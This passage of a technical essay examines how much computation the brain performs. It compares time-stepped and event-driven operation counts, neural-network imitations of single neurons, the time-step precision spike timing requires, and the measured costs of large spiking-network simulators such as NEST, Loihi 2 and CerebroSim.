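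A program that runs synapse code only at spikes can therefore still do as much arithmetic as the time-stepped count implies. Sharing helps because updating the history is usually simpler than calculating a weight change. It helps most when a neuron has few synapses. With 100 synapses, the bottom right figure falls to 10,000.

The measured gains depended on the learning rule. In Clopath's rule, strengthening occurs only while the voltage is high, around the receiving neuron's own spikes, so the program can discard the rest of the voltage history. If those periods last 2 ms and the neuron fires once a second, the program keeps 1/500 of the history. The event-based version was much faster than updating at every step, and its running time was of the same order as that of a rule based on spike timing alone. In the Urbanczik-Senn rule, the error never disappears, so the program has to keep the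 whole history. Plain event-based updating gave little benefit, and with 100 synapses per neuron it was slightly slower than updating at every step. Sharing sped it up, but the implementation works only when every connection's delay equals the time step.

Stapmanns and colleagues also changed the rule itself, replacing the dendrite's continuous prediction with random spikes at the predicted rate, so that the error became a comparison of two sets of spikes. The simulation ran 10 to 30 times faster, about as fast as with ordinary spike-timing rules, and the neuron learned a simple task just as well. They caution that this may not carry over to harder tasks, but it suggests that some of the computation in a voltage-based rule comes from how its designers chose to write it.

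If the brain's learning required an Urbanczik-Senn-style calculation at every synapse, with no computation shared between synapses, 10^14 synapses would need at least 10^17 FLOP/s. This is one of the better arguments for the time-stepped total, but it depends on the brain using such a rule and on no rule requiring less computation learning as well. There is little evidence for the second claim.

### A seven-layer network for one neuron

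For neurons with active dendrites, the alternative to a formula is to train an artificial network to imitate the cell. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) fed random input spikes to a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They trained networks, including their seven-layer one, to predict the model cell's voltage and whether it fired in each millisecond.

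The successful network was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent activity. With 128 channels per layer, it explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. Given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, it gave the first a higher spike probability 99.1% of the time. For the cell without NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

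Carlsmith based his figure of 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron on the operations that the larger network needs for each millisecond of activity:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time bins × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-adds

Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiply-adds

He rounds the sum to 10 million and counts two FLOPs per multiply-add.

More than half of this computation processes inputs that are nearly always zero. If each input carries one spike a second, a program could add the relevant 4,480 first-layer weights whenever a spike arrives, which would take about 6 million additions a second instead of 5.7 billion multiply-adds. But the other six layers would still need about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s because their inputs are not spikes, so skipping idle synapses reduces the total by less than a factor of three. Most of the remaining computation determines whether the neuron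 fires.

Beniaguev and colleagues' own warm-up experiment gives reason to doubt that the cell needs that much computation. They trained a network to imitate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A single hidden unit was enough, but it took the last 80 ms of input, so it applied 8,000 weights every millisecond, or 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. The same neuron received about 330 spikes a second, and the one-jump update, at about 13 FLOPs per spike, would simulate it exactly with some 4,300 FLOP/s. The imitation used nearly 4,000 times as much computation. A convolutional network carries no memory from one step to the next, so it must process the same recent inputs again at every step.

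The comparison with and without NMDA receptors is also ambiguous, because removing the receptors changes two things. NMDA currents in the model fade over 70 ms, compared with 3 ms for the other excitatory currents, and they depend on the local voltage. The warm-up result suggests that a long memory alone is easy to imitate, so the voltage dependence is more likely to be the source of the difficulty. But four hidden units were enough to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, so the hard part seems to be the interaction of many branches.

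Beniaguev and colleagues released their data so that others could look for a smaller network. Carlsmith had reservations about the work partly because it was unpublished, but a journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), has since appeared.

### Smaller networks for the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, argued that the convolutional network was large because its design was poorly suited to the task. Their replacement, the ELM neuron, stores its memory in units that decay at different rates. Every millisecond, a small network uses the current synaptic input and the decayed memories to update those units. A variant, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite.

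Both reached the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had set as good enough for predicting spikes. The table gives each model's size and the computation it implies. The figures for the LSTM (an older type of network with memory) and the two ELM models assume that each parameter is used in one multiply-add per millisecond. The figure for the detailed cell is Carlsmith's very loose estimate.

| Model of the same cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
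|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed biophysical model | – | about 10^13 | 10^24 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |

The computation needed to imitate the same cell at the same accuracy fell about a thousandfold in three years. This is strong evidence that the 2020 figure reflected the fitting method more than the neuron. But the Branch-ELM total is still above 10^17, and nobody knows how much further it can fall.

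All these models update every millisecond, but the ELM results help identify which parts need to. Accurately predicting the output of a cell with 1,278 inputs took between 10 and 20 memory units, with time constants of about 25 ms. So a few numbers for the whole neuron can summarise its past, without a separate history for every synapse. The current at each synapse in the ELM model simply fades, and if all the synapses on a branch share the same decay rate, a program can track their sum and update it when spikes arrive. This supports counting synaptic computation only when there are spikes.

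The ELM neuron's equations include the time between updates, so its memories can fade correctly over a gap of any length. But its small network also changes the memories when there is no input, and one update after 10 ms doesn't give the same result as ten updates of 1 ms. A modeller could try to train a version that updates only when spikes arrive, but this would save little computation for this cell, because its 1,278 synapses, each receiving spikes at 1 Hz, deliver more than one spike per millisecond on average.

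Later work with ELM neurons tested whether such complexity improves task performance, not just whether a network can copy it. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) connected ELM neurons into networks and varied how they split a fixed number of parameters between adding neurons and making each one more complex. The best networks balanced the two. On a text-prediction task, quadrupling the parameter budget moved the optimum from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25. They also found an optimum when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead. This counts against the view that the simplest possible neuron is always the most efficient. It is little evidence about milliseconds, though, because a time step in that task is one character of text. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields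 Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same networks and also updates them at every step.

Other researchers have moved away from step-by-step prediction. *NOBLE* (2025) introduced a neural operator, a network that learns to turn one whole function into another, for human neurons. It predicts a cell's voltage trace in response to an injected pulse of current, much faster than the usual numerical solver. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method from single neurons to an entire cell type, and warns that standard networks may overfit to the time grid they were trained on. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) generates voltage traces from the full course of the input current, and works for kinds of input absent from its training.

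These models show that an accurate imitation doesn't have to advance through time step by step. They can't yet replace the networks above, because their input is a single current rather than spikes at a thousand synapses. They also need the input in advance, and in a network a program can supply it only as far ahead as the shortest transmission delay. If that delay is a millisecond, a model that processes whole waveforms would still have to run a thousand times a second.

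## How short must the time step be?

A time-stepped estimate depends on the length of the step, which the modeller chooses. The table shows how the totals change with that length, assuming 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike a second, and one FLOP each time a synapse is counted. The mixed count adds 10^11 simple neurons at 5 FLOPs each per step.

| Time step | Every synapse at every step (FLOP/s) | Mixed count (FLOP/s) | Synaptic events only (FLOP/s) |
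|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 1 ms | 10^17 | 6 × 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 0.1 ms | 10^18 | 5 × 10^15 | 10^14 |
| 0.001 ms | 10^20 | 5 × 10^17 | 10^14 |

For a given set of spikes, the event-driven total is the same in every row. The mixed total only quadruples as the step shrinks from 10 ms to 1 ms. At shorter steps, neuron updates make up nearly all of the mixed total, so it grows almost as fast as the time-stepped total.

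### Whether the figure describes the brain

The time-stepped total has no upper limit, because a step can be as short as the modeller likes. If shortening the step from 10 ms to a microsecond raises the total from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s while the brain does the same thing, the argument goes, the formula must be measuring the program. The number of spikes is a fact about the brain, because spikes happen whether or not anyone simulates them.

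This is a good objection to anyone who quotes 10^17 FLOP/s without justifying the millisecond time step. But the event-driven total also depends on the modeller as well as the brain, because the modeller chooses how many FLOPs to assign to each event, and added detail can raise that number without limit too.

If some time step is short enough for the brain's tasks, shorter ones only add computation. Digital audio has a similar limit. People can't hear pitches above about 20,000 Hz, and slightly more than 40,000 samples per second will capture everything below that, so faster sampling adds nothing they can hear. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough, so the right step is the longest one that works.

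Noise might set a natural length for the time step, though not necessarily the usual one. If a neuron's spike times vary by 0.1 ms either way from one occasion to the next, the brain can't rely on a single spike to mark a moment more precisely than that. *Introducing numerical bounds to improve event-based neural network simulation* (Cessac, Rochel and Viéville, 2008) gives typical biological limits of about 0.1 ms for the precision of spike times and 0.01 to 0.1 ms for the shortest delay between cells. A step of 0.1 ms would make the time-stepped total 10^18 FLOP/s.

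Noise in spike timing is an imperfect guide to the time step, because a brain can average it out. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of spikes averaged, so a hundred spikes that each vary by 0.1 ms can together give a time accurate to about 0.01 ms. The time step should depend on the precision a task needs, and the only way to find that is to see what goes wrong when steps are too long.

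### Errors from rounding spike times

An ordinary clock-driven program checks each neuron's potential at the end of a step. If a neuron crosses its threshold 0.3 ms into a 1 ms step, the program resets its potential 0.7 ms late. A real neuron's potential, ignoring the refractory period, would have been climbing again during those 0.7 ms. If the potential climbs at 1 mV per millisecond, the simulated neuron starts its next climb 0.7 mV too low. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, show that this error is proportional to the length of the step, however accurately the program solves the equations between spikes.

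Such errors can change how a whole network behaves. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, found that standard methods needed very small steps to reproduce how large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise. As a simple improvement, they proposed estimating when within the step a neuron crossed its threshold. The simplest way to do this is to draw a straight line between the potentials at the two ends of the step and find where it meets the threshold.

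In *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) repeated the test with their own neuron model. Their network had 128 neurons, each exciting all the others and driven by a constant current strong enough to make it fire. They ran it for 10 seconds and measured synchrony over the last five, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A program that rounded spikes to a grid of about 0.03 ms got the synchrony noticeably wrong. A program that estimated spike times between grid points got it right with steps of 0.25 ms, eight times as long.

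The programs had to compute a single neuron's spike times to within about 0.01 ms to reduce the error in synchrony to about 1%. A program that rounds spike times to its time steps needs steps of roughly that length, and updating every synapse that often would take about 10^19 FLOP/s.

Even when the two programs were equally accurate for a single neuron, the one that rounded spike times made a larger error in synchrony. Rounding moves spikes from different neurons to the same instant, while noise shifts each neuron's spikes independently. A 0.1 ms grid may therefore cause errors even if spike times naturally vary by 0.1 ms.

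However, the test network was unusually sensitive. Its neurons were identical and free of noise, so tiny shifts in timing could determine whether they fired in sync. The error disappeared as the network approached unsynchronised firing, which is closer to how the cortex usually behaves.

### The same accuracy at different steps

The time step a program needs depends on its numerical method and the accuracy required. Shelley and Tao compared methods of different orders by simulating a ring of 128 neurons for one second, during which each neuron fired about 11 times. Halving the step halves the error of a first-order method but cuts the error of a fourth-order method sixteenfold. The last column shows the computation each step size would require for 10^14 synapses, at one FLOP per synapse per step.

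| Method | Step for six-digit accuracy | Time-stepped total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-order, with estimated spike times | 0.5 ms | 2 × 10^17 |
| Second-order, with estimated spike times | 0.01 ms | 10^19 |
| First-order | 0.000001 ms | 10^23 |

The fourth-order method does more work per step, but only by a small factor. In this network, it calculates the synaptic conductances twice per step, and the second-order method once. The totals differ by a factor of 500,000 for the same network and accuracy. This is the best evidence that a time-stepped total depends on the method as well as the required accuracy. However, six digits of accuracy is far more than a brain is likely to need, and the fourth-order method keeps its advantage only if synaptic conductances rise smoothly after a spike. If they jump abruptly, it becomes first-order too.

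Comparing neuron models at equal accuracy also changes the mixed count. In Carlsmith's budgets, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons take about a hundred times as much computation as Izhikevich neurons, and a factor of ten of that comes from using a 0.1 ms step instead of a 1 ms step. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long (2014) instead determined the step each model needs for an accurate solution when it fires regularly, using three methods of solving the equations. The leaky integrate-and-fire model needed the least computation, while the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models needed comparable amounts.

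Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, ran a similar comparison with steps from 1 ms down to 0.0001 ms. They fed each model a steady current that made it fire at about 70 Hz, and scored each combination of method and step on speed and accuracy. In 100 ms simulations, a step of 0.01 ms scored best for all three models. At those settings, the run took 4.5 ms of processor time for the integrate-and-fire neuron, 22 ms for Izhikevich's and 31 ms for Hodgkin-Huxley, so the hundredfold gap between the last two shrank to a factor of 1.4.

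The gap closed mostly because the computation needed for the Izhikevich neuron increased. Its best score came from a fourth-order method that evaluates the equations four times per step. At roughly 50 FLOPs per step and 100,000 steps a second, 10^11 such neurons would need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, compared with Carlsmith's 10^15.

That is probably too pessimistic. These tests measure how closely a program follows the exact solution of a set of equations, but the equations only approximate a neuron. When simple models miss a fifth or more of a real cell's predictable spikes, making the numerical error thousands of times smaller than the modelling error gains nothing. Izhikevich's model in 1 ms steps might describe real neurons about as well as the exact solution does, even if the two differ.

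### Firing rates and exact times

A simulation can produce the right number of spikes at the wrong times. With a simple first-order method and a 0.1 ms step, Valadez-Godínez and colleagues' Izhikevich neuron fired 11 times in 100 ms, the same number as in the reference run. But its spike timing scored only 0.19 on a scale where 1 means that every spike matched to within 2 ms and 0 means that the match was no better than chance. This simulation is accurate enough for a task that depends only on how often neurons fire, but not for one that depends on when they fire.

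Morrison and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a simulation should distinguish spike times about ten times more finely than the timescale of whatever it is meant to reproduce. If spikes are rounded to the grid, a task that depends on firing rates over 100 ms can use 10 ms steps, which require 10^16 FLOP/s. A rhythm that repeats every 10 ms needs 1 ms steps, which require 10^17 FLOP/s. A circuit that responds to timing differences of 0.01 ms would need 0.001 ms steps, which require 10^20 FLOP/s (the bottom row of the first table).

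Owls locate prey partly by the difference between a sound's arrival times at their two ears, and some of their auditory neurons are sensitive to differences of less than 10 microseconds (0.01 ms). Brains therefore sometimes use more precise timing than a firing rate captures. But this example is little evidence of how widespread such precision is, because the information used to locate a sound is itself a tiny difference in time, which isn't true of most tasks.

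Learning may be a more common reason to care about timing. Brette and colleagues compared an event-driven program with clock-driven ones at steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms. A single neuron under random input soon fired at slightly different times, and some spikes appeared or vanished, but its long-run statistics hardly changed. In a network of 225 neurons, moments when most cells fired together could be delayed, lost or added. In a neuron with 1,000 synapses that learned from spike timing, even the average firing rate and the distribution of synaptic weights depended on the simulation's precision.

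They explain this with an example in which three spikes reach a neuron within one step and the neuron fires. A clock-driven program treats the spikes as simultaneous and strengthens all three synapses. With exact times, the neuron might have fired after the second spike. The third would then have arrived too late to contribute, and its synapse should weaken. One such mistake can change the course of later learning. The outcome may be no worse, since a network could learn a task equally well with a different set of weights.

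A simulation by Izhikevich and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman might seem to show that every spike matters. When they altered a single spike, the network completely reorganised its firing within half a second. Anyone who wanted to reproduce a particular brain's future spikes, one by one, would then need extraordinary precision. Short steps would be a poor way to get it, though. If a small error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 ms, and the program's initial error is proportional to its step, then making the step a thousand times shorter delays the divergence by

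50 × ln(1,000) = 345 ms

and takes a thousand times as many steps. Morrison and colleagues point out that in a chaotic network, merely adding the same numbers in a different order can create enough rounding error to produce totally different spikes.

For ordinary tasks, the result suggests that the step need not be shortened for every synapse. Synapses release neurotransmitter at random, which constantly adds and removes spikes, yet people still recognise their friends. If real networks are as sensitive as the simulated one, the brain's abilities must depend on patterns that survive the reorganisation, such as the firing rates of groups of cells. If real networks are less sensitive, small timing errors do less damage. Precise timing could still matter for a short while after a stimulus.

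### Precise spikes on a coarse clock

Even when exact timing matters, a program doesn't need short steps. In Morrison and colleagues' method, each spike is stored as two numbers, the step in which it occurred and its exact position within that step. The program still advances every neuron by a fixed time step, but it uses each spike's exact arrival time when it updates the receiving neuron. The step can't be longer than the shortest delay between neurons.

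One version sorts the spikes that arrive during a step by time and advances the neuron's state from each to the next. If the neuron's equations are linear below threshold, the order doesn't matter, and a faster version calculates what each spike will contribute by the end of the step and adds the contributions. The neuron in the tests has three state variables, so each contribution is three numbers. If the receiving neurons share the same time constants, a program can calculate these numbers once per spike, then multiply them by each synapse's weight and add the results, which takes six FLOPs per synaptic event. For 10^14 events per second, that is 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Rounding spikes to a 0.01 ms grid and updating every synapse at each step would take 10^19 FLOP/s.

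The program has to be precise about the timing of both incoming and outgoing spikes. Morrison and colleagues found that handling arrivals exactly brought no real benefit if the neuron's own spikes were still rounded to the nearest time step. When the program handled both precisely and used a cubic curve to estimate when the neuron crossed its threshold, the error fell with the fourth power of the step.

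They also measured running times on a network of 12,800 neurons and 15.6 million synapses. The ordinary program, which rounds spike times, was faster if errors of more than about 0.023 ms were acceptable. For greater accuracy, the time-stamped version was faster because it could take longer steps. A simulation that needs only firing rates, not precise spike times, therefore has no reason to use time stamps.

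Different parts of a network can also run at different speeds. Cessac and colleagues' event-based design lets each neuron that needs a clock set its own. The program sorts spikes into coarse intervals for convenience but stores each spike's time at full precision, which avoids artificial synchrony.

If one synapse in a thousand belonged to a circuit that needed an update every 0.01 ms, and the others needed one every millisecond, the fast synapses would take 10^16 FLOP/s and the rest about 10^17. The fast synapses would therefore raise the total by only a tenth.

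## What brain simulations spend in practice

Simulators' running times can show how well the formulas for counting operations predict the work of a real machine. A program that visits every synapse at every step should take equally long whatever the neurons' firing rates, while one that visits synapses only for spikes should slow down as firing rates rise. Most large simulators use the mixed scheme, so their running times can't show whether a brain's tasks require updates to idle synapses.

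### One square millimetre of cortex

The standard test is a network that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It models every neuron and synapse beneath one square millimetre of cortex. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) gives its size as 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to run this "microcircuit" faster. It reports that ten seconds of activity contain about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. That is an average firing rate of 3.2 Hz.

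The simulator NEST updates each of these neurons every 0.1 ms, but it visits a synapse only when a spike arrives. Kurth, Senk and colleagues ran the microcircuit in NEST on a single computer node with 128 processor cores in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021). Simulating one second of brain activity took 0.67 seconds, which is faster than real time.

| Count | Per second of brain activity | Per second of running time |
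|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events | 9.6 × 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^9 |
| Neuron updates | 7.7 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^9 |
| Every synapse at every step | 3 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 |

Each core can complete at most 16 double-precision FLOPs per tick, at about 2 billion ticks a second, so the node's peak is about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Visiting every synapse at every step would have used all of that, even at one FLOP per visit. It would also have required reading 300 million eight-byte weights 15,000 times a second, which is 36 terabytes a second, or roughly 90 times what the node's main memory can supply. The node therefore could not have performed the full time-stepped count of operations in the measured time.

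The mixed count is far below the node's capacity. At 10 FLOPs per neuron update and one per synaptic event, simulating a second of brain activity takes about 9 × 10^9 FLOPs. The node could do that in about 2 ms at peak speed, but the simulation took 670 ms, so arithmetic explains about 0.3% of the running time.

This gap can mislead anyone who infers the brain's computation from the hardware a simulation needs. The human brain has about 1.1 million times as many neurons as the microcircuit. Multiplying the arithmetic in the mixed count by that factor gives about 10^16 FLOP/s, while multiplying the node's peak capacity by it gives about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Almost all of the larger figure is capacity that the simulation left unused, so it doesn't support a time-stepped total, though it may appear to.

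### Where NEST's time goes

NEST repeats three main tasks: updating the neurons, exchanging new spikes between processes (copies of the program that each hold part of the network), and delivering the spikes through synapses to the receiving neurons. Because spikes take time to travel, the processes only need to exchange them at intervals equal to the shortest delay in the network. Updating is time-stepped, delivery is event-driven, and the exchange is a mix of the two, because it happens at fixed intervals but carries more data when more neurons fire.

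In simulations with simple neurons, delivering spikes usually takes the most time. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, timed networks of increasing size in which each process handled 125,000 neurons, with about 11,000 synapses per neuron. Delivery took more than half the run time in networks of up to 512 processes, or 64 million neurons. In larger networks its share fell below half because exchanging spikes between processes took longer.

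*Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) compared NEST 3.5 with NEST 3.8 on a random network with 90,000 neurons and a billion synapses per node. The newer version cut spike delivery time by 45% and total simulation time by 26%. If the whole saving came from faster delivery, delivery took roughly 58% of the simulation time in NEST 3.5. On the microcircuit, the same upgrade cut total simulation time by 60%.

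The microcircuit is harder to spread over several nodes because its shortest delay is 0.1 ms, so the processes must exchange spikes 10,000 times per second of brain activity. In the random network, where every delay is 1.5 ms, they exchange spikes a fifteenth as often. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) reports that the exchange took up most of the time once the microcircuit occupied a few nodes, and that using more than two nodes hardly made the simulation faster. Brette and colleagues include an early NEST benchmark with the same pattern. The simulation ran 1.3 times slower than real time with a shortest delay of 1 ms, and 7.3 times slower with 0.125 ms. None of the formulas for estimating computation includes a term for exchanging spikes between processes.

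Vogelsang and colleagues also tested how much the arithmetic in delivery contributes to its run time. Their random network learns from spike timing, so each weight change requires an exponential, one of the slower calculations in a simulation. Replacing the exponentials with values from a stored table cut delivery time by only about 5%.

### Waiting for memory

Spike delivery is slow mainly because the data it needs are scattered in memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and reading from main memory takes much longer. NEST stores one sending neuron's synapses side by side where it can, so that it can read them in sequence. But each synapse leads to a different receiving neuron elsewhere in memory, and no arrangement of the neurons keeps every sender's receivers together. In very large networks, a sender's synapses are scattered too, because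 they belong to neurons on thousands of different processes.

Kurth and colleagues found a clear sign of this when they added cores one at a time. They placed the first 32 so that none shared its largest cache. Over part of that range, the running time fell by more than the extra cores alone would explain, because each new core also added cache. The 33rd core had to share a cache, and the simulation abruptly slowed even though the node had more arithmetic capacity.

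Programmers can therefore make simulations much faster without reducing the operation counts. In a companion paper, Pronold and colleagues sorted arriving spikes by destination before delivering them, which cut simulation time by up to 40%. Fetching data from memory shortly before the processor needed them, along with related changes, cut it by up to 50%. The neuron updates and synaptic events stayed the same.

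### The same network on other machines

Many groups have run the microcircuit, so comparing their results shows how much the machine matters. The table gives some of the results that Senk and colleagues collected. GeNN is a simulator for graphics processors (GPUs). SpiNNaker is a computer with many small, low-power cores, designed at the University of Manchester for spiking networks. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

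| Program and machine | Year | Seconds per second of brain activity | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 12 nodes | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 2018 | 20 | 4.4 |
| GeNN, one V100 GPU | 2018 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| NEST, one 128-core node | 2021 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| GeNN, one RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

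These runs differ in some details, such as whether the outside input is a steady current or random spikes, but they all simulate essentially the same number of neurons, synapses and spikes. Their running time still varies 400-fold and their energy per event 200-fold, so the time and energy an event takes depend mostly on the machine and the program.

SpiNNaker's designers planned for 1 ms steps in real time, but the microcircuit needs 0.1 ms steps to produce accurate activity. The first version of the software also divided the work among the cores inefficiently. Together, these two problems slowed the simulation to a twentieth of real time. A year later, a new version of the software that processed spikes in parallel ran the simulation in real time on twice as many boards. SpiNNaker's cores have no floating-point hardware and use fixed-point numbers instead, so the simulation performed no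 FLOPs in hardware.

GPUs have a different overhead, which is the time needed to launch each job. GeNN launches four jobs at every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. At 10,000 steps per simulated second, the launches alone take at least 0.1 seconds for each second of brain activity. Shorter steps would increase this overhead even if the network had no synapses.

BrainScaleS is the extreme case because its analogue circuits imitate neurons directly, without time steps or arithmetic operations. It ran a scaled-down version of the microcircuit 10,000 times faster than real time.

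### A fly brain at different firing rates

Because the microcircuit fires at a nearly constant rate, simulating it can't distinguish work that depends on spikes from work that depends on the clock, but simulating the fruit fly's brain can. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, put the fly's complete wiring diagram on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for spiking networks and keep memory beside each small core. The model has about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million synapses, which reduce to 15 million connections because synapses that join the same two neurons act as one.

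To vary the activity, the researchers made every neuron fire at random at a chosen average rate. They also weakened the connections so that arriving spikes hardly affected the firing, but the chips still had to deliver every spike. They ran the same network in two conventional simulators, Brian 2 and STACS. All versions update neurons at each time step and use connections only when spikes arrive.

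| Firing rate | Synaptic events per second | Brian 2 | STACS, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 7.5 million | 10.1 s | 4.8 s | 0.19 s | 0.10 s |
| 1 Hz | 15 million | 10.1 s | 5.3 s | 0.28 s | 0.18 s |
| 5 Hz | 75 million | 10.7 s | 8.4 s | 0.95 s | 0.76 s |
| 10 Hz | 150 million | 11.5 s | 11.5 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |
| 40 Hz | 600 million | 14.0 s | 25.7 s | 5.8 s | 4.8 s |

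Running time on Loihi 2 scales roughly as an event-driven count would. With 1 ms steps, raising the firing rate 80-fold multiplied the running time by 50. Making the steps ten times shorter would multiply a full time-stepped count by ten, but it only doubled the running time at the lowest firing rate and increased it by a fifth at the highest.

STACS roughly fits the mixed formula, with about 5 seconds of fixed work plus half a second for each hertz of firing rate. Brian 2's run time hardly changes with the firing rate, which neuron updates can explain even if it doesn't visit idle synapses. In 0.1 ms steps, 140,000 neurons require 1.4 billion updates per second of brain activity. At 1 Hz, that is nearly a hundred neuron updates for every synaptic event, because a fly neuron in the model has only about 100 incoming connections. Human neurons have thousands, so spikes would make up far more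 of the work in a human-sized network.

Wang and colleagues also simulated the fly's response to sugar by stimulating about 20 taste neurons. Only about 0.3% of neurons became active, and the average rate across the brain was about 0.1 Hz. Loihi 2 simulated one second of this activity in 12 ms with 1 ms steps, about 350 times faster than Brian 2. At 40 Hz, it was only three times faster. The speed of such chips therefore depends as much on how quiet the network is as on the hardware.

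Even here, memory was the main engineering problem. Each Loihi core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses, and some fly neurons have over 10,000 inputs. Wang and colleagues let inputs with equal weights share one entry in memory, which reduced the most entries any neuron needed from 10,356 to 165. The chips had to send more spike messages, but the network fitted on 12 chips instead of 20 and ran faster in early tests. More recently, *FPGAFly* (2026) fitted a 166,700-neuron fly connectome on a single FPGA.

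### Runs on the scale of a human brain

For years, the best-known large simulation was NEST's 2013 run on Japan's K computer. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the run took 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes, to simulate one second of activity. Later simulations have been much larger or more detailed. The last three rows below come from Feng and colleagues.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
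|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes |

A simulation's slowness is poor evidence of whether its work should be counted per spike or per time step. If NEST had visited all 11.1 trillion synapses on the K computer every 0.1 ms, it would have made 1.1 × 10^17 visits for one second of activity. Spread over the run's 2,482 seconds, this is 4.5 × 10^13 visits per second, less than 1% of the machine's peak of about 10^16 FLOP/s, so the machine could easily have handled the arithmetic under either count. How running time changes with firing rate is more informative. IBM's team, for example, reported that its largest C2 simulation ran 643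 times slower than real time per hertz of average firing rate, which makes sense only if most of the work scales with the number of spikes.

The Fugaku simulation has few neurons for its size because each one is a detailed biophysical model. It ran at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. CerebroSim, which uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, sustained about 3 × 10^5 FLOP/s per neuron. The ratio of nearly 3,000 is only a rough guide, because both figures are per second of running time, not of brain activity, but it suggests how much more arithmetic detailed neuron models can require.

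CerebroSim also shows why human-scale networks of simple neurons use so little of a machine's arithmetic capacity. Each LineShine node's fast memory can supply about 8 terabytes a second, so 18,432 nodes can read or write about 1.5 × 10^17 bytes a second. Their peak is 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a program would have to do about 15 FLOPs for every byte it moves to keep the processors busy. If delivering a spike moves 20 bytes for one addition, the fast memory limits the machine to about 7 × 10^15 additions a second, or 0.3% of its peak. The whole simulation reached about 1% of peak, partly because updating neurons involves more arithmetic per byte than delivering spikes.

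Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains. Capacity is a problem because a simulator typically uses a few tens of bytes per synapse, or several thousand terabytes for 100 trillion synapses. CerebroSim needed at least 4,608 nodes just to hold the whole-brain network in memory.

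The links are a problem because spikes make very small messages. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes, but the network reaches full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent one at a time. Feng and colleagues group messages going the same way, and send each spike during the biological delay before it takes effect. This made the whole program run between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software, with no change to the network.

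They also developed a way to avoid storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program uses a random-number generator with a fixed starting value to recreate that neuron's targets, weights and delays, then discards them after use. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original, with almost no effect on running time. An idle synapse has no stored state and receives no updates. But the method works only if weights come from a random distribution and never change, so it would not suit a network that learns.

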